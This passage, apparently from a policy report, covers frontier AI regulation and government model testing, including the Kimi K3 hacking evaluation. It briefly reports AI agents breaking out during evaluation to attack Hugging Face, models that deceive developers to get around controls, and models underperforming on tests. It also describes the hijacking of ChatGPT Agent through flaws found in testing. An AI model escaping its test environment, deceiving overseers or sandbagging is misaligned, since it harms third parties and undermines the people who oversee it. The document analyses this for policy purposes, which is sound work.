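Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find. The public could read the June letter only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it four days later. Kessler said that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and that CAISI's side of the department was responsible for the assessment work. Transformer reports that CAISI had tested the model, but that its results seem to have had little influence and the decision resulted from a struggle among the President's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. People outside the government cannot easily tell which account is more accurate, partly because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that same month.

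Private decisions also leave room for favouritism. Just Security found it unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the reason was the earlier dispute with the Department of War. There is no proof of this, and the request to OpenAI a few days later suggests that officials were worried about strong models in general. But a published standard would have let people check. The lists of approved customers raise a similar problem, because an official who decides which companies may use the best model for finding security flaws can help one bank or software firm at the expense of its competitors, even unintentionally.

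A company in Anthropic's position also had no clear way to contest the decision. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, so a challenger has to rely on narrower claims, such as that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asking what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, what criteria he would use to lift the restriction and who would decide. A formal procedure would have settled most of the letter's twelve questions in advance.

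Unpredictable decisions may also leave the government with less information. Leicht thinks that developers comply with informal requests because they fear what officials might do otherwise, and that no sensible company will again release a frontier model without asking. Fear may produce cooperation for a while, but a company that expects to lose its product after reporting a flaw has a reason to look less carefully for flaws or to describe them more mildly.

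Leicht also expects that in each intervention, officials will impose too broad a restriction, retreat under criticism, and keep part of it. The block on Fable 5 fits this description, since the controls ended but Anthropic's commitments and Lutnick's right to reimpose the controls remained.

Anthropic and the administration are closer on whether the government should have the power to stop an unsafe release than on how officials should use it. On the day of the block, Anthropic accepted that the government should have this power, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The administration has mostly resisted such rules, and Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Just Security observed that unless the government considers broader rules, the Commerce Department may have only private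 directives to use. Trump signed an order that ruled out a licensing system for AI models, and ten days later his Commerce Secretary had to use export law to demand a licence for two of them.

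## What can the law compel before a model is released?

The Commerce Department used export law to block Fable 5 because no federal statute lets an official stop a frontier model on safety grounds. The European Union, California, New York and China have passed laws that impose requirements on developers before they release a model to the public, and three bills in Congress would create a national law for the United States. How much such a law can compel depends on whom it covers, what a developer must do before release, who can stop a release, and the penalty for a violation.

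### The European Union

The AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to write technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by having people attack it, reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

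The EU's code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign may show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signatory writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the day of release. In the report, the company describes the tests and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report does not need the AI Office's approval, so the company can release the model before officials have finished reading the report.

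Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model directly, and ask a developer to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but a company that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can therefore force a dangerous model off the market, but it would usually act after the release. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Signatories to the code commit to managing risk throughout a model's development, but the law largely doesn't cover a model that a company never intends to sell.

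### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties.

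SB 53 requires a company to keep the commitments in its own framework, but the company decides what those commitments are. If they are all vague, the state has little to enforce. No official can use the law to stop a release, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the company with $30 billion in turnover takes in about every 18 minutes.

California's SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly, and three of its four categories require that harm has already occurred. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the third category covers harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company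 in OpenAI's position could argue that the law did not require a report.

The New York legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, does not ban release, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

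Illinois has since passed its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California carries out its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### China

Among these governments, China has the strictest rules on release, but it designed them mainly to control what AI systems tell the public. Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials interpret this broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The company applies to a provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, whose national office makes the final decision. By March 2025 the regulator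 had accepted 346 services.

A technical document from February 2024 describes the assessment. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, samples at least 1,000 of them, and must get acceptable answers to 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. The tests cover 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and false information. The document also advises developers to watch for dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for them, so a model with dangerous capabilities might still pass.

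The regulator can keep a service off the market by refusing its filing, and can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Fines come from other laws, such as those on data security. The rules do not apply to research or to models that a company uses only internally.

| Law | Who is covered | Due by release | Who can stop a release | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, with heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Tests, risk reduction and documentation | The Commission, usually afterwards | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
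| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and public report | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and accepted filing | The Cyberspace Administration | Suspension, and fines under other laws |

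China's experience shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before release without stopping its industry, since Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. It is weaker evidence about safety testing, because checking whether a chatbot avoids forbidden topics is much easier than checking whether it could help design a virus.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

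Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. The MONITOR Act is a Senate bill by the Democrat Adam Schiff. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the original bill's duties, including independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, with heavier requirements for larger developers. Trahan announced a revised version in November, without Obernolte's formal support.

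| Bill | Who examines the model | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Government evaluators working inside the company | The model meets government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary does not block it |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The government approves it |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |

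SAFE would also have the strongest penalties of any bipartisan American proposal. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The draft would also make developers liable if their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. This liability could matter more than a fixed fine, because damages grow with the harm.

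SAFE's tests would come before a company deploys a model internally as well as before it sells one, which none of the enacted laws requires. Testing this early would help with dangers that begin inside a company, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being evaluated. A government tester who arrives when evaluations begin can prevent such an escape only by checking the test environment first.

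### Who should do the testing?

Government testers don't depend on the developer for their income, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private auditor should have. SAFE would station them inside companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The commission moves its inspectors on after several years so that they don't become too close to the staff. But a government can do this only if it can hire enough specialists.

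Private verifiers can pay market salaries and expand more quickly, but the developers who pay them would prefer favourable assessments. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the credit ratings, and rating agencies gave their top grade to many securities that later failed. A regulator can reduce this problem by assigning verifiers to developers, repeating some of their tests and withdrawing the licence of any verifier that misses serious faults. The regulator still needs some skilled testers of its own to do this.

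Both kinds of tester also need reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed and finds that the framework's most important duties, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. It argues that policymakers should treat the framework as a sequence, starting with the methods. The same criticism applies to all three bills. If Congress required audits now, auditors would have to use whatever tests exist, and a pass might reassure people more than it should.

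### A licence or a power to block?

MONITOR would require approval for every covered model, while SAFE and FRONTIER would let a company release its model unless the government blocked it. The difference is greatest when officials are unsure or slow, because only MONITOR would delay the release until they approved it.

Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Each time FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey sent back the thalidomide application, the 60 days started again, but a less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to wait for approval.

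The case for a licence is therefore strongest when officials might overlook a danger or be afraid to act on it. But a licence works well only if there is a standard that a safe product can meet. Drug companies can run clinical trials, whereas AI developers have no accepted way to show that a model will not do something dangerous. A regulator that demanded proof would have to refuse almost everything, and one that accepted weak evidence would be officially approving models that had not been shown to be safe. Delay also matters more for AI than for drugs, because a model that waits six months for approval may be obsolete by the time it is released.

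For now, a power to block releases seems the better choice, provided that developers must submit their test results some weeks beforehand and cannot release the model in the meantime. Without that waiting period, the regulator may learn of a danger only when the public does. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalising the Trump administration's existing approach, in which officials have decided case by case when a model may be released. Even people who dislike licensing might prefer a statute with published criteria to such case-by-case decisions.

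### Limits on the growth of capabilities

SAFE is the first of these bills to address how quickly a company makes its models more powerful. It would let CAISI require developers to follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The concern is that if AI systems improve their successors, progress could become too fast for anyone to test each new model properly.

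The two kinds of bound have opposite weaknesses. Inputs such as computing power are fairly easy to measure, but they only partly determine what a model can do. If CAISI let a company double its training computation each year, and better methods also made each operation three times as productive each year, the company's effective computation would grow sixfold annually. CAISI could set a lower limit to allow for this, but it would have to guess how fast methods will improve.

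A limit on capabilities deals with the danger more directly, but capability has no agreed unit. An average of many test scores could rise slowly while one dangerous skill rose quickly. Models also sometimes do worse on tests than they could, and a company under a limit would have less reason to look for abilities that its tests had missed.

The oversight requirement may be the most practical of the three, because an inspector can check who approves experiments and who can halt them. It still needs to define oversight carefully, because a researcher who approves 500 experiments in a morning cannot have reviewed them properly.

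CAISI would not have to impose any of these limits right away, but the draft would let it do so if progress became alarming. This is close to what Winter and Bullock mean by optionality. The timing is less suitable because, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

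### The fight over state laws

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although the main federal AI proposals since 2025 had aimed to do so.

After the Senate rejected a ten-year override of state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, the White House tried other routes, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he barred states with "onerous" laws from receiving certain federal broadband money. The order cannot repeal a state law. The department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there was no federal statute on frontier models. In March 2026 the White House therefore asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

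Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan agreed to work with him after Mythos showed what frontier models could do in cyberattacks. Their 269-page draft of June 2026 would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call reported. The narrower bill they introduced in July would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" on audits, incident reports and the disclosure of risks. The November revision made the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep or pass stronger ones.

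Supporters of an override reasonably argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state, so a company should not have to explain its safety plan in fifty different formats. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported the July bill, praised it for replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform standards, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

The best-known estimate of the cost of state AI laws is less persuasive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, calculated that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but those totals cover all AI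 legislation, and only a handful of state laws deal with frontier models. New York also rewrote its law to resemble California's, so a company can use much of the same paperwork for both.

The argument would be stronger if Congress had a strict federal law to offer in exchange. An override without one would remove the only binding American rules on frontier developers.

### Why Congress had passed none of them

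The simplest explanation is that the texts were new. SAFE existed only as a discussion draft a few days old, and Trahan had published only a summary of her revision. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

But Congress had dozens of earlier bills to choose from across its two chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing an AI "kill switch" bill, Josh Hawley had a safety bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that none of the three proposals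 had a timetable for a vote.

The override of state AI laws seems to have been the main obstacle. A bipartisan group of senators was also working on a safety bill, which Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected as early as mid-September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and allowed the government to block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

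Two days after Stan's article, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They wanted binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and strong state laws left in place. The draft appeared to offer some of what they wanted in exchange for state laws they refused to give up. In December, the draft was not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues took seriously.

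The FRONTIER Act had the same problem. The override helped bring Obernolte and Trahan together, and Obernolte was no longer formally on the bill once Trahan removed the override. A sponsor loses safety groups and many Democrats by including an override, or industry and many Republicans by leaving it out. One Republican, Maloy of Utah, has accepted SAFE without an override, and she welcomed the room it leaves for her state to set its own safeguards.

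The administration also preferred voluntary arrangements, as its June order and September accord showed. Members of Congress who expected a veto therefore had less reason to work on a binding bill.

Public opinion did not appear to be the obstacle. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

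The wording of both questions limits what the results can show. Quinnipiac's question named an alarming danger, and the 73% combines people who are very worried with those who are only somewhat worried. AP-NORC's question was more neutral, but people who say AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs, schools or deepfakes. Neither poll asked people to choose between bills, accept a trade-off or rank AI against grocery prices. A politician who shares the public's concern could still expect few people to vote on it.

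Companies and campaigners spent heavily to change that calculation. Leading the Future, a group that favours light regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025 from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues expect political spending on AI to be far higher in the 2028 election than in the midterms.

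This money probably made some members more cautious, but the industry still didn't get what it most wanted. The Senate rejected the override almost unanimously, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked for a veto. Industry lobbying better explains why bills stalled than what they contained, because a few reluctant committee chairs or party leaders can block a bill, while passing one takes both chambers and a president.

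Democrats will retake Congress in January after the November midterms. A broad override is now much less likely, and sponsors of safety bills will get hearings and votes more easily. But most bills still need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes, so a bill will need Republican support. Republicans may again ask for an override in return. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the biggest AI companies' new support for regulation. The companies could help persuade Republicans, but they will also want a say in what the law contains.

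### Do early rules serve large firms or miss their target?

Critics of early regulation often predict that large firms will shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals, or that legislators will regulate the wrong thing. California is a good test of these predictions because its legislature passed a strict bill in 2024 and a much lighter one in 2025.

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training, the developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, and it could not release the model if that risk was unreasonable. The bill also required yearly outside audits. For the worst violations, penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training the first time and 30% after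 that. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximum would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for any later one.

ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) argued that an early version of the bill would hinder AI development in the state where most of it took place and encourage other states to write conflicting laws. The paper also criticised a requirement that data centres monitor customers who might be training large models.

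OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which suggests that it was not a device for protecting large firms. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Among the other leading developers, Anthropic came closest to an endorsement when, after obtaining amendments, it told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Large companies did influence the outcome, but mainly by getting a weaker law for themselves rather than a heavier one for their competitors. After the veto, the legislature dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement, the duty on data centres and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

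The lighter bill, SB 53, did not satisfy the industry either. In a statement carried by the Kiowa County Press, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called it "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and compared its faults to those that had led to the veto. The bill required developers to do little more than publish documents, follow them and report incidents. Legislators can learn little about a bill's burden from a trade group that makes much the same complaint about a strict bill and a mild one.

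Regulatory capture can also happen when a law is drafted. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* that the bill would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses nearly the same figures to trigger disclosure, whereas Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government could intervene.

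Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it even harder, legally, to stop a dangerous model. Hashim also feared that a weak law would use up the political opportunity for a stronger one. That is a more realistic form of regulatory capture than the usual story of crushing start-ups. Waiting also risks capture, because the companies will be richer and better connected by the time Congress acts.

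Critics have a stronger case when they object to which models the law covers. Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. DeepSeek's R1 soon supported this objection, because training its base model took about a thirtieth of the computation set as California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters in use and the number of words or word fragments in the training data. For R1's base model, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

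Newsom criticised the scope of SB 1047 when he vetoed it, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same limitation. The legislature mainly reduced the burden on developers. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and tied the heavier duties to a company's revenue instead of the cost of training. This exempts small firms from those duties, but it also exempts a start-up with billions from investors and little revenue.

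SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions, including the threshold, every year and recommend changes, but the legislature has to adopt them. In the EU, the Commission can classify a model below the EU's threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is powerful or widely used enough, so it could bring a model like R1 under the rules without a new law.

A mistaken threshold does limited damage while the main duty is to publish reports, but it would do more if companies needed a licence. The July version of FRONTIER set its threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. If a licensing law did the same, an American company could wait months for approval of a model just above the threshold, while anyone could download a similar model from abroad that was trained with a thirtieth of the computation.

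## Can public testing bodies judge frontier models?

A power to block dangerous models is of little use to officials who cannot identify them. CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain are mainly responsible for identifying such models, and the AI Office is responsible in the European Union.

### How a government test works

Testers first need access to the model. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. The public version of a model may refuse to write an attack program, so testing it would mostly measure how well it refuses. By testing a version without safeguards, testers can learn what someone could do with the model after stealing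 it or getting around its safeguards.

They then choose dangerous tasks. CAISI must focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to its mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. UK AISI tests hacking with narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and with long attacks on simulated networks. Biology is harder to test, because testers can't let a model help make a virus to see whether it works. They can instead ask the model about laboratory methods, or compare how well people do similar but harmless work with and without it. Researchers call the difference "uplift". CAISI is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, according to NIST.

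Next, testers try to get the best performance they can from the model. Its score depends partly on its scaffolding, the software that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains that testers have to experiment to find the most effective set-up, then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it reached a right answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. In July UK AISI warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

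Finally, the testers write a report. CAISI finished its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese open-weight model, 22 days after the model came out. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a model's release, so they depend on the developer to fix any faults they report or on a minister to intervene.

### The test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes had a week to test it before publishing their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

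They used two hacking tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for milestones on the way. The last milestone is running any code the attacker likes on the target's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, while the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

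The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Strongest American models | 28.5 |

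Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most capable models in earlier tests.

One success in ten attempts is a very rough measurement. By the standard calculation, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because even failed attempts count toward it.

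The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. They also said a real attack would be harder, because their test network had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The assessment does not mention any change by Moonshot in response, and a change might not have helped for long. CAISI (2026) noted about GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however good they are.

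The results still help defenders estimate how long they have before anyone can download a model with a given ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. UK AISI also found that open-weight models trailed by less than the six to ten months it had measured for models from early and mid-2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for strengthening defences depends on a gap of a few months, and these tests support that estimate for hacking.

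A test can achieve more while the developer still controls the model. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent, and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI also attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports, some of which led to engineering fixes. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company had good reason to describe the cooperation as a success, but the flaws and fixes are specific enough to be believable.

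### What a good result can't prove

A model that completes an attack in a test has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor scaffolding or stopped too soon. Government tests are therefore better at confirming that a model has a dangerous ability than at ruling it out.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and what happens in real use. They give three main reasons. Many tests measure the wrong thing; in some multiple-choice tests, for example, a model can find the answer by a shortcut. Benchmark scores also don't reliably predict real-world behaviour, which depends on who uses the model and how. And nobody can think of every way a general-purpose model might fail, so tests can't cover them all.

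The attack on a simulated network avoids the first problem, since a model can't guess its way through 32 steps, but not the other two. A bank has staff who may notice an intruder, and criminals may combine the model with stolen passwords or a bribed employee. The test also measures what a model does when told to attack, but in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents attacked a target that nobody had given them.

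That incident also showed that testing can be dangerous, especially when testers turn off the safeguards. CAISI has since published advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

### What the testers cost

Figures for CAISI's budget run from $10 million to $100 million a year, mainly because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026 |
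| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund |
| $20 million | The yearly limit in the House bill that would write CAISI into law |
| $27 million | The President's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $26 million | The Institute for Progress's estimate for a minimal CAISI |
| $84 million | Its estimate for a CAISI that could do everything the administration has asked of it |
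| About $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate of what it needs |

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026. The House bill authorises $20 million, which permits Congress to spend the money but doesn't provide it. Transformer reports that a procedural rule kept the sponsors from going above that amount. Roll Call reported that Obernolte proposed $100 million in committee anyway, then withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody could yet know the right amount. He repeated his estimate at a July hearing, covered in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, but gave no breakdown.

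The Institute for Progress did publish how it reached its figure of $84 million. About $52 million is for staff on four kinds of work, and the rest covers support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. Developing and running evaluations, together with some work on standards, accounts for $38.3 million of the $52 million. If the other costs are split in the same proportion, judging models would cost roughly $62 million a year. The remainder would cover work such as industry meetings, hackathons and representing the United States in standards bodies. Obernolte's figure therefore looks high if CAISI only tests models, but reasonable if it keeps all its present duties.

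The estimated computing budget of less than $6 million, or 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, may be too low. If a million tokens cost $10, ten attempts at "The Last Ones" would cost at most $10,000. But if testers followed UK AISI's advice and allowed ten times as many tokens, and ran 20 such tests on each of 15 models a year, the bill could reach $30 million. Developers could provide the computing for free, but testers would then depend on them for it.

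Reports also differ on how UK AISI's funding compares with CAISI's. Transformer puts it at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts it at about eight times. The first comparison seems to use a CAISI budget of $15 million and the second $10 million, so both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Mahmood gives more than $330 million for Britain and $30 million for CAISI since 2024, but the British figure is the total commitment over several years.

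The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs the same in a large country as in a small one.

Mahmood counts 20 to 30 full-time staff at CAISI, about as many as its funding allows. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of one technical employee at around $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 and leave almost nothing for computers. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of DSIT, its parent department.

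The EU AI Office is harder to compare. The European Commission counted more than 125 staff there in 2025, but they included lawyers, policy officers and people who promote the use of AI. The same year, the Commission offered outside contractors about €9 million to help it test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $15 million | Roughly $80–90 million | No comparable figure |
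| Staff | 20–30 | Over 100 technical | Over 125 in 2025, many not technical |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it by law |
| Record | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by spring 2026 | Enforcement powers only since August 2026 |
| Power over a release | None | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The two testing records aren't directly comparable, because one counts models and the other counts evaluations, and a model may go through several. But the table suggests a mismatch between testing capacity and legal power. Britain has the most testers but cannot compel developers to do anything, while the EU has that power but has to buy much of its testing from outside. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, has the smallest staff and no power to compel them.

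All three are small compared with an established safety regulator. In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a budget of more than $900 million and close to 3,000 staff to oversee 94 power reactors and other users of nuclear material. The commission also licenses and inspects, which CAISI does not, so the comparison exaggerates the shortfall in testing. But its budget gives an idea of what a regulator might cost if Congress passed a law like SAFE.

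A comparison with what AI companies spend on safety would be less reliable, because they have no common definition of safety spending. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one company could count the whole cost as safety spending and another could count none of it.

### Who controls what CAISI publishes

Three people led CAISI in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, has been CAISI's acting head since then.

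In June officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out Trump's order on frontier AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. NIST's list of CAISI's releases since the pause began includes work on testing methods and assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but no assessment of an American company's model. The Associated Press's statement in November that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad.

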